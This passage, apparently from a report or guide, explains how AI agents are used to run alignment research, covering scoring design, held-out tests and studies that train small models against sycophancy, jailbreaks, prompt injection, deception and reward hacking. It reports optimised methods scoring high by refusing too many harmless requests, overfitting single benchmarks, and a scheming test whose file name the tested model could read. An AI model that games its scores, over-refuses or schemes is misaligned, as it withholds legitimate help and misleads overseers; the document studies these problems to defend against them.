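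These rates come from a test of recall and may not carry over to answers based on retrieved passages. They are still a good reason to tell an assistant that "no source found" is an acceptable answer, and to distrust any uncited sentence in its review.

### Checking one review

Suppose an assistant writes in a review that agents closed nearly nine points less headroom without a literature review, and cites Chen and colleagues. The researcher should first open the link and check the title, authors and year against the reference. If the link is dead, searching for the exact title will usually show whether the paper exists.

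The next step is to find the passage behind the claim and read the text around it. The main text gives the fall from 29.4% to 20.7% and mentions that each condition was a single run. Only the appendix explains that neither run had internet access and that repeated runs differed by more than that gap. A retrieval system could easily fetch the main-text passage without the appendix. Every claim the project depends on needs this check, but a random sample is enough for the rest. Even if 20 citations sampled at random from a long list all hold up, the true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

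To find out what is missing, the researcher needs a second search that doesn't start from the assistant's list. It can use different terms, follow the references of the best papers backwards and look up who has cited them since. It should also ask directly for failed replications and opposing results. The overlap between the two searches gives a rough estimate of how much both missed:

estimated total = (found by the first search × found by the second) / found by both

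If two searches find 40 and 30 relevant papers and share 20, the estimated total is 60 (40 × 30 ÷ 20). Together they have found 50, so about 10 are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because the formula assumes independent searches and most searches tend to return the same well-known papers.

Finally, the researcher should look for newer versions of papers and newer results. The study by Chen and colleagues has appeared under two titles. In one, the agents "reliably" mitigate alignment failures, while the other drops that word and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its November figure of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is not directly comparable with the 51%, because in October the company removed questions that had become too easy.

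## Designing an experiment the assistant can run

After the reading, someone has to turn the safety question into a task that software can score. An agent may attempt the task hundreds of times, so a flaw in the scoring affects all of its results. Two studies of automated alignment researchers (AARs) show the main decisions in designing such a task. Chen and colleagues had their agents reduce ten alignment failures in small models. Wen and colleagues gave theirs the single problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's answers.

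### Naming the behaviour and choosing tests

Chen and colleagues narrowed each failure to one behaviour that a scorer could recognise. For instance, they defined deception as stating something under pressure that the model knows to be false. This excludes lying at a user's request, which they regard as a different mechanism that may need a different fix. They count a model as avoiding hallucination only if it asserts just what a source supports and also stays useful, because a model that answers nothing never makes an unsupported claim.

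They then picked three to five benchmarks for each failure. The jailbreak tests disguise harmful requests by adding a suffix designed to confuse the model, giving the model a role to play, or rewording the request. Each benchmark had to differ from the others in its subject, source of data, scoring or format, so that the same weakness didn't count several times. The sample responses also had to show the behaviour rather than a misunderstanding of the question.

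A test must also leave the model room to improve. Chen and colleagues accepted only benchmarks on which the untrained model scored between 0.05 and 0.9. A model that scores higher has little left to gain, and one that scores lower may lack an ability the test requires. For each failure they chose the model with the most room to improve, so the gains may be larger than on a typical model.

### Setting a baseline and a ceiling

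A score of 75% could be a triumph or a failure, depending on where the model started and how far it could have gone. Wen and colleagues used a measure from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, the main publication of OpenAI's Superalignment effort on supervising strong models with weak ones. A small model, the weak teacher, learns from correct answers and then labels new examples, making some mistakes. A strong model, the student, trains on those labels. A second copy of the strong model trains on the correct answers, and its score is the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is

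PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student scores 75%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 1 means the student did as well as if it had been trained on correct answers, and 0 means it did no better than its teacher.

The PGR can also be negative. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that students did worse than their teachers on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption, when the data no longer resembled the teacher's training data. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) notes that the measure is invalid if the teacher outscores the ceiling. A narrow gap between teacher and ceiling is also a problem because it magnifies errors in the student's score. With a gap of 20 points, an error of one point changes the PGR by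 0.05, but with a gap of 2 points it changes the PGR by 0.5. This is one reason Wen and colleagues looked for two models whose scores were far apart.

Chen and colleagues used headroom closed, which has the same form but replaces the teacher's score with the untrained model's and the measured ceiling with a perfect score.

Measuring a ceiling requires another training run, whereas a perfect score is known without one. But a perfect score may be impossible to reach, for example because some of the labels are wrong. A PGR of 0.5 and a headroom closed of 0.5 are therefore not equally good results.

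### Combining several benchmarks

An agent needs one number to raise, so the benchmark results have to be combined. Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of the headroom closed on each of the n benchmarks:

geometric mean = (h₁ × h₂ × … × hₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a method closes 0.9 of the headroom on two benchmarks and none on the third. The ordinary average is 0.6, but the geometric mean is 0 because one of the factors is zero. A method that closes 0.3 on all three gets 0.3 either way. The agent would prefer the second method if scored by the geometric mean, but the ordinary average would lead it to prefer the first, which may work only because of quirks in those two benchmarks.

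The disadvantage is that the total becomes very sensitive to the worst benchmark. If the first method closed 0.01 of the gap on the third test, its geometric mean would rise from 0 to 0.20, even though a difference of 0.01 could easily be noise.

The problem gets worse with more measures. In later runs, Chen and colleagues had agents work on ten safety dimensions at once, and a single one left at its baseline would have wiped out the progress on the other nine. They switched to a formula that counts how many dimensions improved, k, and multiplies:

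score = (k / 10) × geometric mean over the k improved dimensions

Closing 0.2 on all ten dimensions scores 0.2, whereas closing 0.9 on one and nothing on the rest scores only 0.09.

Scoring several benchmarks is worth this trouble because methods optimised for a single one did not generalise. Chen and colleagues had one team of agents optimise for a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a document take control of the model. The winning method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two others that the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% and −11.9%. The negative figure means that the training made the model worse on that benchmark.

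Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents and a different benchmark for each team. All three teams raised their score on their own benchmark, but the average change on the benchmarks they had not seen was within 0.03 of zero. This is stronger evidence than the prompt-injection result because it comes from three separate searches. It doesn't show how many benchmarks are enough, and Chen and colleagues recommend using as many as possible.

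### Keeping some tests hidden

Agents can overfit even to several benchmarks, so Chen and colleagues gave their benchmarks three roles. The agents optimise one group, a held-out benchmark tests whether the improvement carries over, and capability benchmarks detect damage to other skills.

The agents know the names of the benchmarks they optimise for, as human researchers would, but never see the test questions. They submit a trained model, and a separate program runs the tests under a user account whose files the agents can't read. They are not told which benchmark is held out.

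A good held-out benchmark tests the same mechanism in a different setting. For power seeking, it uses text-adventure games that were not in the optimised set. For prompt injection, it tests an agent that uses tools, where the optimised benchmark used plain text. A test of a different mechanism would be a poor choice, because a method could fail it despite fixing the intended problem.

Chen and colleagues also used the held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so the chosen method's score on it is somewhat too favourable. They used Petri, an open-source auditing tool, as an independent test. In Petri, one AI model invents a scenario and talks to the model under test, and another rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 to 10, where 10 is the least safe.

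They also used Petri to check the benchmark scores. For two failures, they audited methods from the bottom, middle and top of the ranking. On deception, the untrained model was rated 7.5. The method near the bottom was worse, at 8.1, although its benchmark score was slightly positive. The middle method was rated 5.4 and the top one 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, with most of the gain in the lower half of the ranking. With only four methods per failure, this is weak evidence, but it suggests that a team should audit several high-ranking methods instead of trusting their order.

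### Limiting the side effects

Because a method could make a model safer by making it useless, Chen and colleagues tested every trained model on 300 MMLU questions on academic knowledge, 200 GSM8K school mathematics problems, and 200 IFEval prompts, which measure how precisely a model follows instructions. A method fails this check if the 95% confidence interval of its score on any of the three benchmarks lies entirely below the untrained model's interval.

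This check can miss large drops in score. With 200 prompts, a score of 70% has a margin of about 6 points on either side, so a model can lose about 12 points before the two intervals separate. Chen and colleagues put the limit at roughly 11 to 13 points. In their main runs, the instruction-following score fell under the method reported for each of the ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases, and all ten methods passed. The check rules out a collapse, but a team that wanted to put such a model into a product would need far more prompts, because halving the margin takes four times as many.

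Refusing more requests is an even easier way to look safe. In the single-benchmark jailbreak runs, some methods closed an average of 95.2% of the headroom on one test but failed a check for excessive refusal. Those that passed closed 43.1%. One rejected model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

For the runs on ten dimensions, Chen and colleagues also rejected a model if it produced more gibberish (which a judge would rate as harmless), recognised more often that it was being tested, or became significantly worse on any one dimension. On a model with 32 billion parameters, the highest-scoring submission reached 48.0 out of 100 but refused too much, so without the refusal check the agents would have won by making the model less helpful. The best submission that passed every check reached 21.6.

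### Making each run cheap

Wen and colleagues had to make different choices because their agents were looking for a training method rather than a fix for a particular behaviour. They used a teacher with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. Both are small enough that a training run takes less than two hours, but the teacher still does better than chance. The drawback is that some approaches may look bad only because the models are weak. Reinforcement learning methods, for example, mostly failed here but might work on more capable models.

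The models judged which of two chat replies is better, whether a mathematical solution is correct, and whether a program works. Each area had an in-distribution test set, which resembled the training data, and an out-of-distribution set, which was harder or came from elsewhere. For programs, the training problems were easy or medium and the out-of-distribution problems were difficult. The two sets should be tested separately because a method can work on familiar data and fail on the rest, as the image-corruption results show.

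Wen and colleagues removed all the correct labels from the agents' workspaces and had the agents send their predictions to a remote server, which returned the PGR. They also balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty, so that a model couldn't guess the label from how hard the problem looked.

The researchers put no limit on the number of submissions, although this made it easier to game the score. In their trials, a limit helped only when it was very strict, at about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. Under looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully. But a test set that returns a score hundreds of times is no longer an independent test, even if the agents never see a label. The out-of-distribution sets did not solve this, because some methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and programming data worked just as well on them.

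Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on the chat data alone and tested whether the best ideas carried over to the other two areas. Burns and colleagues took a similar precaution in 2023, when they set aside about half of the language tasks and their largest model, GPT-4, while developing their methods.

### Questions that resist scoring

The post *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* argues that even imperfect measures organise a field, because researchers agree on what counts as progress. A commenter on the post objects that bad measures are worse than none because they mislead people, and that physics would have lost most of its later progress if physicists had settled on a number to maximise after Galileo. The objection is most convincing when the available measure is a poor proxy for what matters.

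Rare failures are one such case. If a model receives a million requests a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, the model will give about one harmful answer a day, but a benchmark of a few hundred questions will almost certainly find none. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave several models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% when it answered each one 10,000 times.

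So many samples would be too expensive for an agent testing hundreds of methods. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling instead. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, collect k answers from that version, and correct for the change:

estimated risk = (1/k) × Σ [ p(x) / q(x) ] × harm(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of answer x from the original model, q(x) is its probability from the unsafe version, and harm(x) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 50 of 500 answers from the unsafe version are harmful, and the original model is a thousand times less likely to give each of them. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original model is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 answers from the original model would usually produce no harmful answers.

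The method matched the results of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It still needs a judge that can recognise the harm, and an unsafe version that fails in the same ways as the original. Rewording the request can also change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Chen and colleagues suggest such estimates as a target for future agents, but have not tried this. They also propose software that would build a realistic evaluation from a few examples of a new failure that nobody has a test for yet.

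Failures that appear only over days of work pose a different problem, because each test takes so long. Chen and colleagues' agents could try about 150 methods because each took half an hour to train. If it took two days of agent work to see whether a method had helped, five agents testing 150 methods would need 60 days. Two proposed remedies are to find short tests that predict the results of long ones and to have a model predict which methods deserve a full trial. Both need at least occasional checks against real long runs. Chen and colleagues worry that safety research will otherwise progress more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get.

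The hardest thing to measure is whether a technique will keep working on more capable models, which frmsaul lists among the problems that are difficult to reduce to a number. The usual proxy is to repeat the test on a larger model. Chen and colleagues tested models up to 4.7 times the original size and, in a separate experiment, had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Weak-to-strong training is itself a proxy, in which the weak teacher stands in for humans supervising a superhuman model.

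Burns and colleagues give two reasons that comparison may be too optimistic. Today's strong models may have difficulty imitating a weaker model's mistakes, while a future model will probably be very good at imitating people. Current models have also read a great deal of text by capable humans, so they have already seen examples of the skill the experiment tries to bring out, and no such examples would exist for superhuman skills. In other sciences, later experiments tend to expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't count on this, because a company may deploy the dangerous model before the error is found.

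### How well assistants design experiments themselves

In both AAR studies, people had already chosen the data, baselines and measures, which seem to be the parts of an experiment that models design worst. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM design high-quality experiments?*, gave seven models the research problem and method from each of 300 machine-learning papers and asked them to plan the experiments. GPT-5.2, one of the seven, scored the plans against the published ones. The average score was 14.8 out of 30. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 18.6, with 4.6 out of 5 for planning additional analyses but only 2.0 for choosing datasets. No model scored above 3 for datasets, baselines or measures. Web search made no significant difference for five of the models, and GPT-5.2 did worse with it.

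The scoring may partly explain the pattern. Several datasets can be equally suitable, but a plan earns more points for choosing those in the paper. The models also date from late 2025, and current ones are much stronger.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found similar weaknesses in newer models. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers, one of them about the personas that language models adopt, and had researchers who wrote those papers review the results. The agents' hypotheses were much like those researchers' own, but the agents tested them on small datasets that they had picked by hand or generated, and gave up the most ambitious hypotheses after a weak negative result. On the personas question, the agent planned to spend about 42 hours comparing three methods but settled on the first after five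 hours.

An AI reviewer noticed that the data were hand-picked, but listed this among many minor complaints, and the agent responded by adding caveats instead of collecting better data. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same faults. Two research questions are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Still, a researcher can look for these faults in any plan.

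Agents do better when the measures are fixed. More than half of the methods in Chen and colleagues' study used matched pairs, training examples that differ only in the feature under study. An agent proposed the best method for deception, which used prompts that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. This was a well-designed control because the model had to learn to respond to the truth of the statement rather than simply contradict the user.

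Other mistakes are easy to miss because people seldom make them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming (the pursuit of a hidden goal) in a file called "scheming_test.py", a name the model being tested could read.

Tests that are too small are the easiest fault to prevent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates near p, an experiment needs roughly this many test items for each model, if the two samples are independent:

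n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

When success rates are near 50%, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 400 items, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600. Before the agent runs anything, a researcher can ask it how many items the experiment needs and what result would make it abandon the idea.

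## Running experiments to find better training methods

Once people have chosen the data and how to score results, an agent can take over the search for a training method. Most of the evidence on how well this works comes from studies by Wen and colleagues (April 2026) and Chen and colleagues (August 2026). Both studies involved Anthropic researchers and used Anthropic's Claude models. The agents beat a human comparison group in both, but neither comparison was on equal terms.

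### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

Wen and colleagues gave their agents the weak-to-strong problem, in which a student model must learn from the labels of a teacher an eighth its size and outperform that teacher. For a human comparison, two members of the team first spent seven days tuning four known methods on the chat data, where the task is to judge which of two replies is better. One method trained the student on all the teacher's labels, and another only on those the teacher was confident about. A third drew out the student's own judgement without labels. The last used reinforcement learning to teach the student to write critiques that would help the teacher judge. Their best performance gap recovered (PGR) was 0.23.

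Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data for five days, a combined 800 hours. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97, which means it worked almost as well as training on correct answers.

The agents had several advantages over the people. Two people working eight-hour days put in about 112 hours in a week, a seventh of the agents' total. The people tuned existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also ask for a score as often as they liked, and 0.97 is the highest of many scores on the same test questions. These advantages probably don't account for the whole difference between 0.23 and 0.97, but the comparison doesn't show how an agent would do against a person with the same time and freedom.

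### One discovered method, step by step

Wen and colleagues published outlines of five of the methods. One, EM posterior, reached a PGR of 0.78. It treats each of the teacher's labels as evidence and weighs it against the student's own prediction.

The method begins by asking the untrained student which of two replies, A or B, is better. It might use three wordings and show the replies in both orders, which gives six answers. For each answer, it records the margin, log p(A) − log p(B), which is positive when the student gives A the higher probability. It then combines the margins into a starting probability p that A is better.

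Next, the method estimates how far to trust the teacher on this particular example. It looks at four features, x: the teacher's confidence, the average margin, how much the margins vary, and whether the student leans the same way as the teacher. From these it calculates two rates:

t = σ(a·x + a₀), the chance that the teacher picks A when A is better

f = σ(b·x + b₀), the chance that the teacher picks A when B is better

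The method has no correct answers, so it can't simply count the teacher's mistakes. Instead, it looks for the values of a, a₀, b and b₀ that make the teacher's actual labels most probable, given that

P(teacher picks A) = p·t + (1 − p)·f

Bayes' rule then combines the two opinions. If the teacher picked A,

P(A is better) = p·t / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

Suppose the student gives A a probability of p = 0.3 of being better than B, but the teacher picks A. If the teacher is reliable on examples like this one, with t = 0.9 and f = 0.2, the probability rises to 0.66, so A is now the more likely answer. If the teacher is close to guessing, with t = 0.6 and f = 0.5, the label has little effect and the probability rises only to 0.34.

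The student now trains on these probabilities instead of the teacher's labels. Training should improve its predictions, so the method uses the new predictions to estimate t and f again, recalculates the probabilities and retrains the student. It does two such rounds. The "EM" in the name stands for expectation-maximisation, the statistical term for alternating between estimating hidden answers and refitting a model. After training, the student answers on its own.

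The other four methods also try to work out which labels to trust:

| Method | What it does | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | Finds a pattern in the student's internal activity that separates better from worse replies, favours labels that agree with it, then adjusts the student until swapping the two replies no longer changes its verdict | 0.93 |
| Overlap density | Keeps the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student itself groups similar examples | 0.75 |
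| MDL curriculum | Trains on the half with the most confident labels, then on everything in smaller steps | 0.68 |
| Epiplexity | Keeps labels that the student finds learnable and moves the others towards 50:50 | 0.62 |

Wen and colleagues had expected many of the agents' successful directions to fail, and they describe overlap density as "alien". But the MDL curriculum is very close to one of the methods the two humans tuned, which used only confident labels, and it scored about three times as high as the humans' best result. Some of the agents' advantage therefore probably came from trying many variations on ordinary ideas. The agents' methods became more complex at first, but later the PGR kept rising with little added complexity. The agents often tested the effect of removing a component, and they dropped most of the components that did nothing.

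### Moving the methods to other data and a production model

A method that exploits some peculiarity of the chat data would be of little use on other data. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods to the mathematics and programming data. They could adjust settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's judgements before training, which were much poorer for code.

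The team tested EM posterior on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and a set of preferences about helpful chat replies. The best configuration gained only 0.5 points, within the noise, which was disappointing. EM posterior relies on the student model's initial judgments being useful, and here the margins were too weak to correct many labels. The team had prompted the model only for a one-word choice between A and B. They suspect that a better prompt, such as one that let the model reason first, might have worked, but they did not try one.

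Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective one, but the full report identifies it as EM posterior, whose PGR of 0.78 was well below the best method's 0.97. The failure is a reason for caution about applying results from small models to large ones, though it doesn't show how the best method would have done.

### Mitigating ten alignment failures

Chen and colleagues gave their agents ten problems closer to what a company has to fix before releasing a model: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with two to seven billion parameters. A method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

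The agents were not allowed to write the training answers themselves or take them from any stronger model. Otherwise, the small model could have improved just by imitating Claude, and the experiment would have revealed little about the methods. Of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed, 74% instead used text the small model had generated itself, usually alongside public datasets and examples built from templates.

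According to Anthropic's August summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the headroom, depending on the failure. Sycophancy was lowest, at 26.4%. On deception, the agents reached 82% in the main run and averaged 85% over several runs.

The improvements also appeared in tests that the agents had not optimised for. For all ten failures, the model trained with the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Chen and colleagues also applied the selected methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and those models improved on the held-out benchmarks too. In the Petri audits, the trained models behaved more safely than the untrained ones on almost every failure, whether the conversation lasted one, three or five turns. Together these results are stronger evidence than the benchmark scores alone, but the models were fairly small, and nobody checked whether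 the improvements would survive the heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks that production models usually go through.

Averaged over the ten runs, the best score reached about 80% of its final value in the first quarter of the search. A team with a limited budget might therefore do better with several short searches than one long one, though Chen and colleagues did not test this.

Larger training sets made little difference. For most failures, the high-scoring methods did not use more data than the low-scoring ones, though the typical size ranged from about 300 examples for social bias to 2,800 for hallucination.

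### Why the sycophancy methods worked

Chen and colleagues also tested whether the gains came from better training data or from a better training objective (the quantity that training is designed to minimise). They repeated the sycophancy search under three sets of restrictions.

| What the agents could use | Most headroom closed |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, any permitted data | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, unaltered public data | 6.0% |
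| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation, any permitted data | 18.7% |
| No restriction on method | 26.4% |

Freedom to build the data did not help by itself. The big improvement came from self-distillation with a frozen copy of the model as the teacher. Training brings the student's predictions under pressure closer to the teacher's predictions without it, for instance by minimising

KL = Σ p log(p / q)

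where p is the probability that the teacher gives to each possible next word, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all the words. Say the teacher gives Canberra 0.9 and Sydney 0.1, while the student, under pressure, gives them 0.4 and 0.6. The KL is then 0.55. If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, it drops to 0.04. The student learns how strongly the teacher prefers one answer to the other, whereas a written example would only show it which word came next.

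The winning method of the unrestricted search also improved the teacher. It used activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity as it answers, to push the teacher away from the pattern associated with sycophancy. The student then learned from this less sycophantic version of itself. About three-quarters of the methods in that run used steering.

The size of the gap is partly due to the geometric mean, which depends heavily on the worst benchmark. On a benchmark of feedback on users' work, even the restricted searches closed 37 to 41% of the headroom with supervised fine-tuning alone. On another, based on requests for judgement in personal disputes, supervised fine-tuning closed less than 2%, self-distillation 12.9% and the unrestricted method 33.3%. The experiment had one run per condition and covered one failure, so the order of the two lowest results is not informative.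 The jump from about 5% to 18.7% is more convincing, and it suggests that a team should let its agents change the objective as well as the data.

### Larger models and a successor model

Fixing one failure at a time can make another worse without anyone noticing. In two further runs, Chen and colleagues had twelve agents spend a week improving ten safety dimensions at once, first on a model with 32 billion parameters and then on one with 72 billion. Each agent had eight high-end chips, so each run had about 16,000 chip-hours available. The scores came from Petri audits because running several benchmarks for each of ten dimensions would have taken too long.

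The best acceptable method scored 21.6 out of 100 on the smaller model and 38.7 on the larger one. The average audit rating, where 10 is the least safe, fell from 6.20 to 4.92 for the smaller model and from 6.54 to 4.30 for the larger one, so both still behaved badly fairly often when an auditor tried to provoke them. More time might not have helped much, because the agents found the best method for the larger model 80 hours before the end, and none of the 112 later submissions beat it.

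The ten dimensions hardly traded off against one another. On the larger model, 141 of 227 submissions improved all ten. The main tradeoff was with helpfulness, as on the smaller model. Of the 90 rejected submissions, 84 refused too many requests, including every one that outscored the winner.

In the trial closest to how a company might use such agents, Claude Sonnet 5 worked to improve a stronger model, reversing the usual roles. The stronger model was an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic gives its products. The difference in ability was small, with scores of 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the safety gap on a Petri audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

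Sonnet 5 did this with about 2,400 training examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Anthropic calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. Chen and colleagues compare it with published training recipes for open models, which used between 300,000 and 1.4 million human or synthetic preference comparisons, or roughly 125 to 580 times as many examples. Neither ratio compares equivalent tasks, because the full procedures have to teach a model good behaviour in general, while Sonnet 5 was working on ten known failures and got a score on them after every attempt. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the audit that produced the 65% score, so part of that result may not carry over to other tests.

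In the trial, Chen and colleagues let Sonnet 5 change only the training data, to limit the resources each attempt used. The sycophancy experiment suggests that Sonnet 5 might have done better if it could also have changed the training objective.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

For a human baseline, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 people who had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average. Each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. They could use AI to find papers and help with writing, but the ideas had to be their own. A second expert reviewed every submission, and the research team then carried out each idea with three random seeds.

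The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. A team of agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass the human idea. If all five agents ran throughout, the model use cost about $130, while a full eight-hour human submission cost $1,200. The $130 excludes the computing power the agents needed for training.

The 6.4-hour figure understates how well the humans did. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents took 8.6 hours on average.

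The zeros have a lot to do with the rules. Unlike the agents, the researchers couldn't run their ideas, see a score and try again. A researcher who saw that one unimproved benchmark had brought the total to zero might have fixed the problem in an afternoon. To make up for the lack of feedback, the best human idea for deception included instructions for what to do if the first round of training had too little effect or damaged other skills.

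The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. If 150 methods were all equally good and the typical error in their scores was 3 points, the top score would be about 8 points above the true value. The human score comes from only a few ideas per failure, so luck raises it much less. The held-out and Petri tests confirm that the agents' methods improve on an untrained model, but don't show how much better those methods are than the human ideas.

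In its summary, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% on deception with the humans' 20%, which makes the gap look especially wide because the 20% is the average of six researchers' ideas, while the 85% is the average of the best results from several agent runs. Anthropic also reports there that the agents' best method did 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead. The two methods also worked in much the same way.

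Chen and colleagues take this as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents find promising methods, and people refine them. They don't treat it as a direct comparison. Their reading seems fair. The study shows that a cheap search with constant feedback beats expert proposals without any, which is useful when deciding how researchers should spend their time. Testing whether the agents have better ideas would require giving experienced researchers the same chips and the same scores for a few days.

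### Whether to choose the agents' starting point

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people should tell agents where to begin. In April, Wen and colleagues ran two teams of nine agents. In one team, each agent got its own deliberately vague direction, such as trying interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, or considering whether to give some training examples more weight. The agents in the other team chose their own directions. They quickly settled on a few approaches, such as self-training, and made slower progress. They ended with almost three times the human PGR, so somewhere below 0.69, while the directed team reached 0.97.

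In August, human direction made no clear difference. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that each started from one researcher's idea with 30 that didn't, and the two groups performed about equally well. A second experiment on jailbreaks was more like the April one. It included seven runs each for teams with no human idea, teams that shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different idea. The teams without a human idea did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

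The guidance itself was quite different. A vague direction like "reweight the data" leaves the agent to find a version that works, and it keeps the agents from all pursuing the same idea. The August agents received a complete proposal and had to implement it faithfully before they could drop it. In the jailbreak runs, the search did not stay varied for long, even with five different ideas. Wen and colleagues had already noticed during development that specific ideas prepared in advance worked badly, although Claude had written those ideas.

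The problems differed too. Weak-to-strong training has no standard solution, and the approach that undirected agents settled on was not the best one available. For sycophancy or jailbreaks, the literature already points to methods that work fairly well, and all the August agents could read a survey of it. For this reason, Chen and colleagues warn that their experiment tests only whether a human should pick the starting point for agents that have already read many human ideas, not whether human ideas help at all.

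The April comparison also had only one team in each condition. A difference of almost 0.3 in PGR is large, but repeated runs can vary a lot, and the August result is based on many more runs. The April and August agents ran on different models, so a newer model may need less help.

*FML-bench* (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine-learning tasks, including privacy, fairness and robustness. Agents that improved early and searched in a consistent direction tended to do better, while a greater variety of solutions was not associated with better results. This fits the August study, but it is only a correlation, and an agent that happens to start in a good direction will look both focused and successful.

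Giving each agent a different vague direction still seems worthwhile for a new kind of problem, because it takes almost no effort and may keep the agents from all making the same mistake. There is little reason to pay experts for detailed starting ideas if the problem is well studied. This doesn't apply to choosing the goal. Detailed human direction made a large difference when Li and colleagues had agents create benchmarks.

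Chen and colleagues also used a novelty filter to widen the search on sycophancy and power seeking. Claude Sonnet 5 looked up earlier work and rated how surprising each proposal was on a scale of 100. Only proposals rated above 60 went on to training, and the agents could resubmit as often as they liked. With the filter, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human experts' ideas scored 36 and 41, so by this measure they were no more original than the unfiltered agents' ideas.

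The filter raised the benchmark score only for sycophancy, but the novel method did better in the Petri audits only for power seeking. In those audits, the novel sycophancy method barely improved on the untrained model. One search for each failure is too little evidence to conclude that novelty helps or hurts. The filter does give a team an easy way to get a second, different candidate to compare with the first in an independent audit.

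### Starting from a single bad example

The agents in both studies needed existing benchmarks. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that starts from a single example of bad behaviour and writes its own training and test data. It follows a fixed sequence of steps, unlike the agents of Wen and colleagues.

A3 first forms a hypothesis about why the example caused the model to fail, such as that the model gives in when a user rejects a correct answer. The agent creates each later hypothesis by changing at most two things about an earlier one, taking into account which kinds of question have caused failures so far. For each hypothesis, it generates 20 questions that should provoke the failure and 20 harmless counterparts. In the sycophancy data, the harmless counterparts are cases where the user is right to correct the model. A run had ten rounds of five or six hypotheses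 each, for a total of over 2,000 questions.

The agent sets aside the hypotheses that differ most from the others as a separate test. A second agent then fine-tunes the model, choosing the settings and how much ordinary training data to mix in. It has up to 30 attempts to bring failures below 5% while losing no more than 1% on tests of general ability and keeping wrongful refusals and objections low.

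Zhang and colleagues tried this on Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, for sycophancy, political bias and jailbreaks that combine several tricks. On a separate sycophancy test that A3 wrote, the failure rate fell to 5.3%, just above the target, and the model wrongly resisted a justified correction in only 1.1% of cases. On an independent sycophancy benchmark, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The improvement is real, but the gap between 5.3% and 42% shows that results can look much better when the agent that fixes the problem also writes the test. On an outside test of political neutrality, the score rose from 45.7% to 70.4%. Scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning stayed within the margin of error.

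The method did less for another model, Llama-3.1-8B, whose failure rate on A3's sycophancy test fell by little more than two points. This model lost general abilities easily, so the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training mix, leaving only 15% for the safety problem. That was probably sensible, because when the researchers used the settings that suited Qwen, Llama's score on a general knowledge test fell from 46% to 12%. An agent that adjusts the settings for each model is useful here even if it never produces an original idea.

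### Restoring a model's safety training

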